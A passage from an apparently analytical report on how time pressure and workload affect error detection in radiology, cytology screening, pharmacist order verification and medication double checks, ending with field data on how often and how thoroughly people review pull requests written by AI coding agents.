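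AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a closer comparison by Stefan Lazic, a radiologist at St George's in London. For each scan in which someone had missed an abnormality, he randomly chose an earlier scan read by the same person, of the same body part, for the same clinical reason and at about the same time of day. The 27 CT scans with a miss had taken an average of 25.8 minutes to read, and the matched scans 25.0. For 30 X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes.

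Lazic compared only times, so his results can't support AuntMinnieEurope's summary that speed matters less than other human and technical factors. His sample was also small. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference in CT times runs from about 8 minutes shorter to 10 minutes longer, so the data don't rule out a large effect of haste.

Both results could also arise if hard scans take longer to read and radiologists miss more in them, even when extra time helps with every scan. Suppose 2,000 scans each contain one abnormality, half the scans are hard to read, and every reading takes either 10 or 20 minutes.

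| Scans | Read in 10 minutes | Missed | Read in 20 minutes | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 36 (4%) | 100 | 2 (2%) |
| Hard | 200 | 60 (30%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |
| All | 1,100 | 96 (9%) | 900 | 162 (18%) |

The slow readings have twice the miss rate of the quick ones, even though doubling the reading time halves the misses in easy scans and cuts them by a third in hard ones. If the hospital relied on these overall rates and told everyone to finish in ten minutes, misses would rise from 258 to 340.

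This is confounding by case difficulty. Matching removes only part of it, because two head scans ordered for the same reason can differ greatly. The scans with missed abnormalities were all abnormal, whereas many of the controls may have been normal. Abnormal scans probably take longer to report, if only because there is more to describe.

*Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* (Patel, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) sorted 254 errors into 190 findings that the radiologist had not noticed and 64 that the radiologist had noticed but misjudged. Radiologists read 6.0 cases an hour on the shifts with unnoticed findings and 5.0 on the shifts with misjudged ones. The unnoticed findings also came later in the shift, at the 24th case on average, compared with the 18th for the misjudged ones.

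This roughly fits the theory that time mainly affects search, although radiologists look at some unnoticed findings without recognising them. Patel and colleagues had no error-free cases for comparison, so they could measure only how the mix of errors changed with speed. The mix may have changed because slow shifts had more MRI scans, in which misjudgements made up a larger share of the errors. Still, a study that counts overlooked findings and misjudgements together could find little connection between time and error even if hurried radiologists overlook more.

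### Errors on busy shifts

The number of scans in a shift depends less on the difficulty of any one scan than reading time does, but it can mislead statistically in other ways. *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* covers 2,922,377 examinations, with 4,294 major errors, by a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. Shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for shifts overall.

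That looks like a large effect of workload, but a shift of 100 examinations has ten times as many chances to contain an error as a shift of ten. If every examination carried the same small risk, however busy the shift, the average size of a shift with an error would be about

mean + variance/mean = 67.6 + 60.24²/67.6 ≈ 121.

The observed average was 119, so these figures provide no evidence that the risk per examination rises with volume. However, the errors occurred nine hours into the shift on average, with a peak between the tenth and twelfth hours. Errors spread evenly over a ten-hour shift would average five hours in. Fatigue is a plausible cause of the late errors, unless radiologists also read most of their scans late in the shift.

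Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, avoided the first trap by counting errors per 1,000 examinations. The rate was 1.34 on shifts of up to 19 examinations, 1.88 on shifts of 20 to 28, and 2.60 on longer lists. In a finer division, shifts of 67 to 90 examinations had a rate of 3.03, which is 2.26 times the lowest. If workload caused all of the difference, limiting every shift to 19 would reduce the overall rate of 2.36 by 43%. (The paper's own figures, "226% higher" and a 57% reduction, misstate these ratios.)

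Ivanovic and colleagues recommend a limit of 19 to 26 examinations per shift. Those numbers come from a search for the cut-off points that gave the most significant differences. The search returned 26 when they divided the shifts into two groups, 19 and 28 for three, and 24, 66 and 90 for four. Such a search will return a best cut-off even if errors rise smoothly with the number of examinations.

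The researchers could not adjust for the complexity of the more than 250,000 examinations. They suggest that busy shifts may contain more simple scans, in which case the true effect of workload would be larger than it appears. But they also did not adjust for shift length, so some of the effect could come from long hours rather than haste. Earlier studies put major errors at 2% to 6% of examinations, roughly ten or more times the rate recorded in the researchers' database, so the database holds only a fraction of the errors.

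More complete checking finds many more problems, at least in trainees' reports. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (2026), consultants disagreed with 144 of 993 reports, and 56 of those disagreements (5.6% of all reports) were serious enough to change the patient's management.

Workload and tiredness are hard to separate in comparisons of day and night work. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a review from 2025, cites major discrepancy rates for MRI and CT scans of blood vessels of 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, also from 2025, night reports needed slightly fewer corrections than day reports, though the difference was not significant. Radiologists at that hospital handled 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, so the lighter load may have offset their tiredness.

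### Can anyone justify a minimum reading time?

Some radiologists and vision scientists argue that nobody yet knows enough to set a minimum reading time. They reason that if radiologists ordinarily spend less than a second on each image, doing so can't be negligent. By one count, the number of images a staff radiologist had to interpret per minute of the working day rose from 2.9 in 1999 to 16.1 in 2010. A radiologist who reads 34 abdominal CT scans a day, each with 679 images, and spends 90 minutes on calls and breaks has 0.86 seconds for each image.

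These two figures don't fit together well, since 16.1 images a minute leaves 3.7 seconds for each. The shorter time assumes a radiologist with the annual output of a private practice who reads only abdominal CT. Common practice is only weak evidence of safe practice, because a whole profession can come under the same pressure to hurry.

The objection to measuring time per image is stronger, because a computer can turn the same scan into slices one or five millimetres thick. A fixed time per image would make the thin version take five times as long to read, for no clear benefit. The time needed also varies with the abnormality, as the viewing-time experiment with chest X-rays showed.

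Opponents also expect a minimum reading time to do some harm. Radiologists who have to keep looking may abandon correct findings or report things that aren't there. If everyone reads more slowly, either working days lengthen or scans go unread. Opponents cite as a warning the 80-hour weekly limit that New York introduced for trainee doctors in 1989. The head of the commission behind it later wrote that the number came from informal reasoning on his porch. Such limits have not consistently made patients safer.

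According to Radiology Business, Muroff and Berlin conclude that speed does not influence accuracy at all, because there are accurate and inaccurate radiologists at every speed, and specialists may be both faster and better in their own field. But comparing different radiologists doesn't show what happens when one of them has to hurry, which is what a limit is meant to prevent.

Most of these objections apply to a minimum time for each image or scan. They apply less to a limit on scans per shift, which lets a radiologist spend seconds on one scan and half an hour on the next. Ivanovic and colleagues cite two national guidelines that limit workload in this way. In 2012 the Royal College of Radiologists in Britain recommended that radiologists read at most six CT or MRI examinations an hour, or two if they are complex. In 2022 its Japanese counterpart recommended at most four an hour. Over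 nine hours these rates allow 54 and 36 examinations, well above the 19 to 26 that Ivanovic and colleagues propose.

Opponents are right that nobody has found the minimum time a radiologist needs. If detection declines gradually as reading time falls, as the search formula implies, no such minimum exists, and shorter readings still miss more.

### A lawsuit over logged viewing time

Lawyers have brought cases without waiting for a scientific standard. ACR Bulletin (2020), the magazine of the American College of Radiology, describes a Florida case in which a 64-year-old man on blood thinners hit his head on a filing cabinet. The radiologist reported scalp swelling but allegedly missed bleeding inside the skull. The hospital sent the man home, and he later died.

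A family's lawyer subpoenaed a radiologist's keystroke records, which showed that the radiologist had spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on 691 images of the head and neck. Health Imaging's *Seconds spent interpreting CT scans results in $2M settlement to widow* quotes the lawyer calling this pace, about half a second per image, "insanity". The parties settled for $2 million, so no jury considered the argument. North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2024) reports another $2 million settlement, over a patient who lost part of an arm after a radiologist spent less than two minutes on ultrasound images of the arm.

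ACR Bulletin replies that radiologists scroll through slices much as people watch a film, that the College has no standard for minimum reading time, and that lawyers would probably not raise speed unless there had been an error. This last point seriously weakens the evidence, because lawyers examine logs after an error and never see the equally quick readings that were correct. The logged time would be more informative if compared with the same radiologist's usual time for similar scans, as Lazic did. Some times are clearly too short, as in a federal case covered by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, where a radiologist signed reports on CT scans in under 30 seconds.

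### The 100-slide limit in cytology

US law limits the workload of cytotechnologists, the specialists who examine Pap test slides under a microscope for abnormal cells from the cervix. Roberson (2012), in a comment to a federal advisory committee, quotes the rule, which allows one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and forbids laboratories to use that number as a performance target. The 100 slides must take at least eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes each, and a person who screens for four hours may examine only 50. The supervisor must also set a personal limit for each cytotechnologist and reassess it every six months.

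The rule followed a *Wall Street Journal* story of November 1987 about "Pap mills" that gave screeners an incentive to rush. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) reports that some laboratories at the time paid by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Ann Moriarty, a cytopathologist, told Paxton that the numbers in the rule "were just decided upon without any scientific backing". PathologyOutlines, a reference site, lists daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia, 32 in the UK and 25 to 50 in Italy.

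Later evidence suggests that 100 slides a day is too many for the best results. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* combines three large trials of machine-assisted screening. People using the machines found 19% fewer abnormal slides than people who screened by hand under strict limits (less than six hours a day, no more than 50 slides and at least six minutes on each), but 7% more than people who screened by hand without those limits. If the trials are otherwise comparable, the restricted screeners found about 30% more abnormal slides than the unrestricted ones, though differences between the laboratories could account for part of that.

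*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) tested the effect of speed directly. Three cytotechnologists used a machine that picks out 22 small areas of each slide. If none looks abnormal, the cytotechnologist can pass the slide without examining the rest. Over eight weeks the researchers asked the three to work faster. They went from 87 slides a day to 118, and their time per slide fell from 5.0 minutes to 3.7.

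The share of slides that the three participants called abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, or to 8.6% if calculated from the counts for each person. The fall is statistically significant with either figure. Colleagues rescreened all the slides and found that the share of abnormal slides the three had missed rose from 3.8% to 7.0% (P = .08). The study had only three participants and no comparison group, but Elsheikh reports that a second laboratory using a different machine got a similar result, with abnormal findings falling from 15.5% to 10.5%.

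The three searched less and also raised their threshold for calling a cell abnormal. They made fewer borderline diagnoses, and a larger share of the patients with those diagnoses tested positive for the virus that causes most cervical cancer (59% against 48%), as one would expect if they were letting the more doubtful cases pass. Speed therefore seems to have caused decision failures as well as search failures. In interviews, the three said they had ignored subtle signs and could not have kept up the pace.

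### Choosing a cap without a threshold

Moriarty would base the workload limit on the detection rate a laboratory wants. If the goal is to find 95% of abnormal slides, and screeners achieve that when they read 40 slides a day, the limit should be 40. This method doesn't require a threshold, but it requires measurements of detection at several workloads, a decision about how many misses are acceptable, and money for the extra staff.

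Regulators can base workload limits on poor measurements. When the Food and Drug Administration approved the machine with 22 areas in 2003, it allowed 200 slides a day. *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force* (Elsheikh, 2012) shows that the highest average rate in the supporting trial, 230 slides a day, came from a person who screened for 4.2 hours a day. The manufacturer had scaled the result up to eight hours without allowing for fatigue or breaks. At 200 slides a day, after handling slides and entering results, a cytotechnologist has 2.4 seconds for each area. Elsheikh's task force recommended an average of no more than 70 slides a day, with a slide counting as half if the cytotechnologist looks only at the selected areas.

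A cap can also be set for each person, as the US rule requires. An inspector told Paxton that, in practice, laboratories give 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists the legal maximum of 100 slides a day. Setting a personal limit requires evidence of how much each person misses, and a supervisor without that evidence has little reason to choose a lower number.

Even an arbitrary cap on workload can help by preventing the most rushed screening. Someone who screens 200 slides by hand in eight hours has 2.4 minutes for each, and on the search curve, losing a minute matters most when reading time is this short. Moriarty believes that workload limits are a main reason quality has improved since 1988, although other reforms came in at the same time. A cap helps in this way only if the slides over the limit wait for another reader instead of going out unread.

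A workload cap can also encourage the haste it is meant to prevent. Moriarty had heard rumours of employers who told staff to finish 200 machine-assisted slides before going home. Elsheikh's participants treated the requested speed as a quota even though the researchers had told them it wasn't one, and two used timers to keep pace.

Enforcing the limit properly also requires a record of active review time. The inspector told Paxton that laboratories check whether anyone has exceeded 100 slides in a day but often fail to check the hours. He said he had never seen a laboratory catch an offender itself. An August draft revision of the New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026) limits gynecological slides to 80 within the overall maximum of 100. The calculation counts only hours spent examining slides, not breaks or other duties.

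## Pharmacist verification and double checks of medicines

Hospitals usually require a pharmacist to approve a doctor's order before a nurse can give the medicine. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* describes this step, called order verification. The pharmacist considers the patient's age, sex, weight, kidney function, allergies and other medicines, and decides whether the dose, route, frequency and duration are appropriate. The pharmacist opens each new order from an electronic queue and either approves it, which releases the medicine from the pharmacy or a locked cabinet on the ward, or contacts the doctor about a problem. US hospital inspectors expect pharmacists to review nearly every order in advance, except when waiting could harm the patient. A hospital that meets this expectation has nominal coverage close to 100%.

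Pharmacists find a lot to correct. At a hospital in Jeddah, 52 pharmacists intervened 14,144 times on about 155,649 inpatient orders in the first three months of 2020, or once for every eleven orders, according to *A Methodological Assessment of Pharmacist Therapeutic Intervention Documentation*. Counting the faulty orders that pharmacists approve is much harder, because a missed error becomes known only if somebody notices it later.

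### Orders per shift

*Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* covers order verification at a large medical centre in Houston from July 2011 to June 2012. Fifty pharmacists verified 1,887,751 orders, and staff reported 92 verification errors, or 4.87 per 100,000 orders. Pharmacy Times' *What makes pharmacist mistakes more likely* gives the study's error rates for shifts grouped by the average number of orders each pharmacist verified: 2.58 errors per 100 shifts at 100 to 200 orders, 8.44 at 201 to 400, and 11.11 above 400.

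These are errors per shift, so, as in the remote radiology company's records, they would rise with workload even if the risk per order stayed the same. From the middle of the lowest band to the middle of the next, orders per pharmacist double and errors rise by a factor of 3.3. If the number of pharmacists on duty was the same, the risk per order rose by about 60%. Above 400 orders, errors rose by another third, which is no more than the extra orders alone would produce. Neither comparison is precise, because there were only 92 errors across the three bands. The error rate also varied with the number of pharmacists on duty, so the assumption of equal staffing may be wrong.

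A bigger weakness is that staff reported errors voluntarily. If Houston's doctors needed correcting as often as Jeddah's, about 170,000 of the orders were faulty, and pharmacists who missed only 92 would have caught more than 99.9% of them. It is far more likely that most misses went unreported. Kevin Garey, one of the researchers, told Pharmacy Times that the process was remarkably safe overall, but a count of voluntary reports can't establish that. The researchers also didn't propose a workload limit. They said that further studies would have to identify how many orders a pharmacist can safely verify in an hour, according to Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs* (2015).

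Malone, Abarca and colleagues (2007), in *Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics*, used an outcome that does not depend on anyone admitting a mistake. They surveyed 672 community pharmacies in 18 US metropolitan areas and used three months of insurance claims to count how often each one dispensed medicines that can interact harmfully. The odds of dispensing such a combination rose by about 3% with each unit of pharmacist workload. The odds were also higher in pharmacies whose software gave detailed information about interactions. Either the software made pharmacists less careful, or the pharmacies that bought it differed in other ways, such as serving sicker patients. Busier pharmacies may also have differed in ways other than workload. The count also includes some combinations that a pharmacist noticed and dispensed after calling the doctor and agreeing that they were justified.

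*Community Pharmacists' Subjective Workload and Perceived Task Performance* (Chui and Mott, 2012) cites several other studies that link dispensing errors to the number of prescriptions per hour, per day or per pharmacist. Search theory would also predict more errors at higher volumes, but none of these figures shows how fast detection falls as the queue grows.

### What a second checker can add

For some medicines, hospitals also require a second person to check the dose before a nurse gives it. If each of two nurses has a 60% chance of noticing an error and they work independently, both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so together they catch 84%. If the second nurse merely repeats the first one's conclusion, they still catch only 60%. More generally,

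combined detection = p + (1 − p)s,

where p is the first checker's detection probability and s is the chance that the second checker catches an error the first has missed. In the independent case s is 0.6, and in the case of repetition it is zero. The hospital pays for two people either way.

Two nurses who each catch 60% of errors may together catch fewer than 84%, even if they work in separate rooms. If half of all errors are easy, with a 90% chance of detection, and half are hard, with a 30% chance, one nurse still catches 60% on average. Two nurses working separately catch 99% of the easy errors and 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall. The second nurse catches a smaller share than the first because most of the errors the first one missed are hard. An ambiguous order or a badly printed label can have this effect because it misleads both nurses in the same way.

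Knowing that somebody else will check may also make people try less hard, which psychologists call social loafing. If it lowered each nurse's chance of noticing an error from 60% to 37%, two nurses checking independently would together catch about as many errors as one nurse who felt solely responsible. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) surveyed 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals. Of these nurses, 15% said that they sometimes relied too much on the second person, while 30% said that some of their colleagues did. And 45% agreed that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double check, such as a calculation error.

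Second checks catch some errors. An abstract indexed alongside *Medication-error reporting and pharmacy resident experience* describes how a second verification of outpatient orders for injected cancer drugs increased the number of corrected errors by a third. Three of the ten additional errors could have caused serious harm. By those figures, the first verification caught 30 of at least 40 errors, or at most 75%. The true share could be much lower, because nobody counted the errors that both checks missed.

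### Independent and primed checks

An *independent double check* is a second check by someone who does not know the first checker's result. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) examined how often this happens on nine wards of an Australian children's hospital. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. They classed a check as "primed" if one nurse shared information that might influence the other, such as a dose she had already worked out. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

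Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses.

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

A compliance report based on completed double checks would have shown 93.5% compliance, but the policy required independent checks, and compliance with that requirement was 1%.

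After statistical adjustment, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check than without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Westbrook and colleagues conclude that primed checks conferred no benefit, a stronger claim than their data support. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 35% lower odds to 21% higher, partly because nurses left so few doses unchecked. The study also can't show whether independent checks work, since it observed only 36 of them. Its best-supported finding is that independent checks are rare, even where the rules require them.

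For the other 1,577 doses, double-checking was optional, and nurses did it for about a quarter. The odds of an error were 29% lower with a double check, and the errors tended to be less serious. The difference between the compulsory and optional results is small enough to be chance. If it is real, perhaps a nurse who asks for a check has a real doubt, whereas a compulsory check becomes a routine to get through. That would fit what happened when a hospital made a minimum withdrawal time compulsory for colonoscopies. However, nurses were also more likely to ask for an optional check when they weren't multitasking, and the lack of multitasking alone could have prevented errors.

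Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

### Do double checks reduce errors?

A systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, published before the Australian study, found insufficient evidence that double-checking medicines leads to fewer errors or less harm than a single check. Of the 13 studies it covered, ten were of poor or fair quality and only seven tested for a link between double checks and errors, according to NursingCenter's *A Literature Review of Independent Double Checks* (2019). Five relied at least partly on staff to report their own mistakes. Of the three good-quality studies, one found a significant reduction in errors, one did not, and one measured only whether nurses followed the procedure.

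The good study without a significant result was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, and its results still favoured double checking. The researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. When hospital policy required only a single check, 9% of nurses caught the wrong dose and 54% caught the wrong drug. When it required a double check, 33% of pairs caught the wrong dose and 100% caught the wrong drug. The pairs did better than we would expect from two nurses checking independently at the single-check rates, which is 17% for the wrong dose and 79% for the wrong drug. With so few pairs, this could be due to chance. It could also be due to the choice of drugs, because the double-check group handled insulin and the single-check group a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin whatever the policy.

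A much larger hospital trial from 1992 compared single and double checks over about 129,000 doses on three wards for older patients. The recorded error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with a single check and 2.12 with a double check. Schwappach and colleagues note that the trial's researchers doubted such a small difference mattered in practice. If each check took 6.4 minutes, as in the Australian hospital, staff would spend about 124 hours to prevent one error.

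That estimate is probably far too pessimistic, because the trial took its errors from charts and incident reports. *Opioid Room of Horrors* (Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues, 2025) cites error rates of 15% to 26% of doses, at least fifty times the rate the trial recorded. If double checks prevented the same proportion of unrecorded errors (29%), preventing each error would take between one and a half and two and a half hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are, and most do the patient no harm. But a hospital that relied on its incident reports could overestimate the time needed to prevent each error by a factor of fifty or more.

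### What a signature leaves out

Many studies of double-checking count signatures. Machado, Henrique and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, treated a nurse's note, date and stamp on the prescription as proof of a double check. Of 260 prescriptions with a recorded check, 11 (4%) had a missed antibiotic dose, compared with 27 of 192 (14%) without one. The rate was 70% lower with a recorded check, although the paper describes this as a 30% reduction. The study also counted a dose as missed if nobody had marked it as given. A nurse who keeps careful records would therefore appear both to double-check more and to miss fewer doses, even if the second check had no effect.

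Observers on a ward can see which parts of a double check take place, which a single signature for the whole process would not show. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, describes observations in a British children's hospital that divided the process into 15 steps. Nurses double-checked 11 of the steps at least 90% of the time, but they double-checked only 30% of dose calculations. Independent work probably matters most at that step, because a second nurse who accepts the first one's answer cannot notice an arithmetic error.

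Hannou and colleagues saw something similar in a training exercise at Lausanne University Hospital, whose geriatric department requires an independent double check for every opioid dose. They asked 86 pairs of nurses, healthcare assistants or doctors to prepare morphine and give it to a mannequin. Two assessors scored each pair on seven items: separate checks of the patient, drug, dose, route and time, going back to the original prescription and medicine, and speaking clearly aloud. The median pair performed one of the seven. About half checked the dose (48%), while 24% checked the patient's identity and 9% the route.

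The exercise also contained four planted errors. A pair had a 60% chance of noticing that the patient's wristband did not match the record, 63% for an expired bottle, and 55% each for a documented opioid allergy and for morphine of the wrong strength or form. On average the pairs found 58%, the rate expected from two independent checkers who each catch 35%. Participants may have been less careful with a mannequin in a training room than they would be with a patient, although they knew that assessors were watching. Including doctors, who seldom give medicines themselves, did not lower the median, which was also one of seven among the nurses and assistants.

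In the survey of Swiss oncology nurses, 83% were confident that they detected every important inconsistency in a medicine. They worked with different drugs in different hospitals, so they may have been right. But their views on double-checking are hard to reconcile, since 94% were convinced of its benefits as their unit did it, while 28% called it an often superficial routine.

### Why nurses skip or shorten the check

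The review by Zhao and colleagues attributes most lapses in double-checking to working conditions. In one survey of 48 children's nurses, 85% named interruptions as an obstacle, 83% named staff shortages and heavy workloads, and 65% said that a second nurse was not always available. Other studies mention crowded medication rooms and newly qualified nurses who are reluctant to challenge a senior colleague. In one hospital, new graduates double-checked 97% of the relevant medicines while preparing them but only 80% at the bedside. Several nurses are usually already in the medication room, but for a bedside check the nurse has to ask one of them to come along.

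Nurses also decide for themselves when a check is worthwhile. They are more likely to ask for one if they consider the medicine dangerous, find the calculation difficult or have little experience with the drug. They are less likely to confirm a patient's identity if they know the patient well. This saves time but makes errors in familiar cases harder to catch, as happens when code reviewers trust an author whose code is usually sound.

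These causes call for different remedies. A reminder might help a nurse who forgets the check, but not one who has no second nurse available because the ward is short-staffed. The review found reports that training with reminders, continuing feedback and barcode-based audits raised the share of checks that nurses carried out, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent. More importantly, studies often measure adherence by whether a second check is on record, so a hospital can raise that figure by getting more nurses to sign, even if they do no more independent calculations.

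Observation is expensive, so hospitals can do it only for short periods, and the observers in the Australian study worked only between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. People may follow the rules more closely when someone is watching, so the usual share of independent checks may have been even lower than 1%. Observers also can't tell whether a nurse who looks at a label takes in what it says.

### Keeping double checks for the most dangerous drugs

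The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organisation that works to prevent medication errors, replied to Koyama's review with *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*. It agreed that good studies were scarce but argued that hospitals should continue to use independent double checks judiciously. Weak evidence of a benefit does not show that there is none, and the studies mostly tested nurses' usual practice, which was rarely an independent check. Australian Pharmacist's *Double-checking does not always reduce medication errors* reports similar advice that pharmacists should keep checking independently until there is more research, particularly when dispensing controlled drugs.

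One reason to limit double checks to certain medicines is that a missed error does more harm with some than with others. Six minutes of a second nurse's time is easier to justify for insulin or chemotherapy than for a vitamin tablet. Another reason is that nurses need time to do the checks properly. The Australian hospital required a double check for 69% of observed doses. With a much shorter list of medicines to check, the same number of nurses would have time to calculate each dose separately and compare their answers afterwards.

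Many hospitals already decide which medicines to double-check by type of drug, though their lists are long. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, 97% of the hospitals that answered required a double check before giving injected chemotherapy, 85% before giving intravenous medicines generally and 83% before giving children's doses. The question excluded controlled drugs because the law already requires a double check for them.

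*Medical error in neonatal units*, a recent survey, covered 89 units in Italy. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked the preparation of all drugs. Units with no second check had 1.65 times the odds, which was not a significant difference. The units more likely differed in size or in willingness to report mistakes, neither of which the comparison adjusted for, since it is hard to see how checking only the dangerous drugs could be worse than checking nothing.

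Barcode scanning could leave fewer items for a second person to check. Nurses in one Dutch study reviewed by Zhao and colleagues said that their electronic system completed five of the seven steps of a double check by comparing the scanned patient and medicine with the record. Fatigue doesn't affect these comparisons, but they can't show whether the prescribed dose is right for the patient, and a medicine that matches a wrong order will pass the scan. Zhao and colleagues recommend that hospitals reserve compulsory double checks for higher-risk situations, state exactly what "independent" means and provide enough staff to carry out the checks.

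## Field data on how people review AI-written work

GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, publicly records who opened each of their pull requests, who commented on it and who approved it. Several groups have used these records to measure how often people review changes written by AI agents and what signs of effort the reviews show. None of them measured detection probability, which would have required planted faults or a record of which approved changes later failed.

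### How often a person reviews AI-written changes

Estimates of the share of AI-written pull requests that a person reviews range from 16% to nearly 90%. The highest estimate comes from a study of 2,860 projects reported in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026).

| Source | Pull requests | What counts as human review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | All submitted, popular projects | A comment from a person | 16% |
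| Duma and colleagues | All submitted, projects that also had human-written ones in the sample | A comment from a person | 30% |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged, AI projects, June 2026 | A formal review by someone other than the author | 71% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, projects using agents, February 2026 | Any human part in the review, even by the person who ran the agent | About 88% |

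The definitions explain some of this spread. Duma and colleagues treat a change without comments as unreviewed, so they don't count a maintainer who reads it and silently approves it, while Bodkin and colleagues do. The choice of projects also matters. In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare AI and human authors, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of AI-written pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones. In the remaining projects, the share for AI-written ones was about 10%. The low overall figure therefore reflects those projects more than how people treat AI-written code.

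Reviewing habits also seem to have changed quickly. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged AI-written pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to roughly 12% by February 2026, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-written ones. They interpret this as projects becoming unwilling to merge agents' work unchecked, as they had at first. But in the median project, the share without review was near zero in every month, so a minority of projects must have produced most of the unreviewed merges. The overall rate could have fallen because those projects changed their habits or because projects that were already more careful began using agents.

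Projects that merged some changes unreviewed skipped review for 69% of AI-written changes to tests, 41% of those that reorganised existing code and 25% of bug fixes. Being selective looks like a sensible way to save attention for riskier changes, although a badly written test can let faulty code through for years.

#### Who counts as an independent reviewer

The person who asks an agent for a change is often the only one who looks at the result. It is unclear whether that person is reviewing the agent's work or checking their own. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who took part in each project's reviews and averaged the shares across projects.

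| People who took part in the review | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

(The 34.5% is much higher than the 12% for February 2026 because it covers the whole period and gives small projects as much weight as large ones.)

Whether AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code depends on whether the agent counts as the author or only as a tool. If the agent counts as the author, someone other than the author reviewed 65.5% of AI-written changes, compared with 48.0% of human-written ones. If it counts only as a tool, the figure for AI-written changes drops to 25.4%.

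The second reading seems closer to the truth for finding at least some kinds of flaws. Somebody who ran an agent didn't write the code and may well spot a bug in it. But if they misunderstood the problem when they wrote the instructions, they will probably review the code with the same misunderstanding, like a nurse who already knows the first nurse's answer. An organisation that reports human review of AI-written changes should therefore say whether the person who requested a change counts as its reviewer. McIntosh and colleagues faced much the same choice with changes that only their authors had approved.

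### Reviewers who approve more with experience

Agarwal and colleagues contrast the rise in coverage with the habituation that Yu and colleagues reported, but both could be happening. Agarwal and colleagues counted changes that nobody had reviewed, while Yu and colleagues looked only at reviews that took place. If a project starts reviewing every AI-written change but does so less thoroughly, its nominal coverage rises even though its inspection depth falls.

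Yu and colleagues used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that five coding agents submitted to projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, which gave 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. They then compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

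| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Reviews that only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Although approvals rose overall, 28% of the reviewers became less approving between the first and second halves of their reviews. Another 52% became more approving, and the rest did not change.

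#### Longer waits

The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. Like the interval from upload to approval in the Qt study, this includes the time a change spends waiting. If an agent submits a change at 6 p.m. and someone reviews it at 7:30 the next morning, the latency is 13.5 hours, however long the reading took.

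Yu and colleagues attribute the longer waits to growing backlogs and conclude that reviewers spent less time actively inspecting code. The backlog explanation is plausible, but they had no record of active review time, so they inferred the drop in inspection time entirely from the comments. Latency had almost no correlation with approval. A second or third review of the same pull request would also have a long latency, because latency is measured from when the pull request opens.

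#### Habit or justified trust

Yu and colleagues made several comparisons to test whether reviewers approved more because agents wrote better code. If so, the trend would be harmless or even welcome.

General leniency among reviewers is an unlikely explanation for the rise in approval of AI-written changes. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approval of AI-written ones rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. But improvements in the agents could also produce a rise confined to AI-written code, and all four of the main agents received updates that year.

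The median size of AI-written changes stayed about the same, so smaller changes can't have made reviewing easier, though fewer bugs might have. Yu and colleagues also estimated the effects of experience and calendar date separately for each reviewer, and experience accounted for nearly all of the trend. But experience and date increase together, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so these estimates can't reliably separate the two effects.

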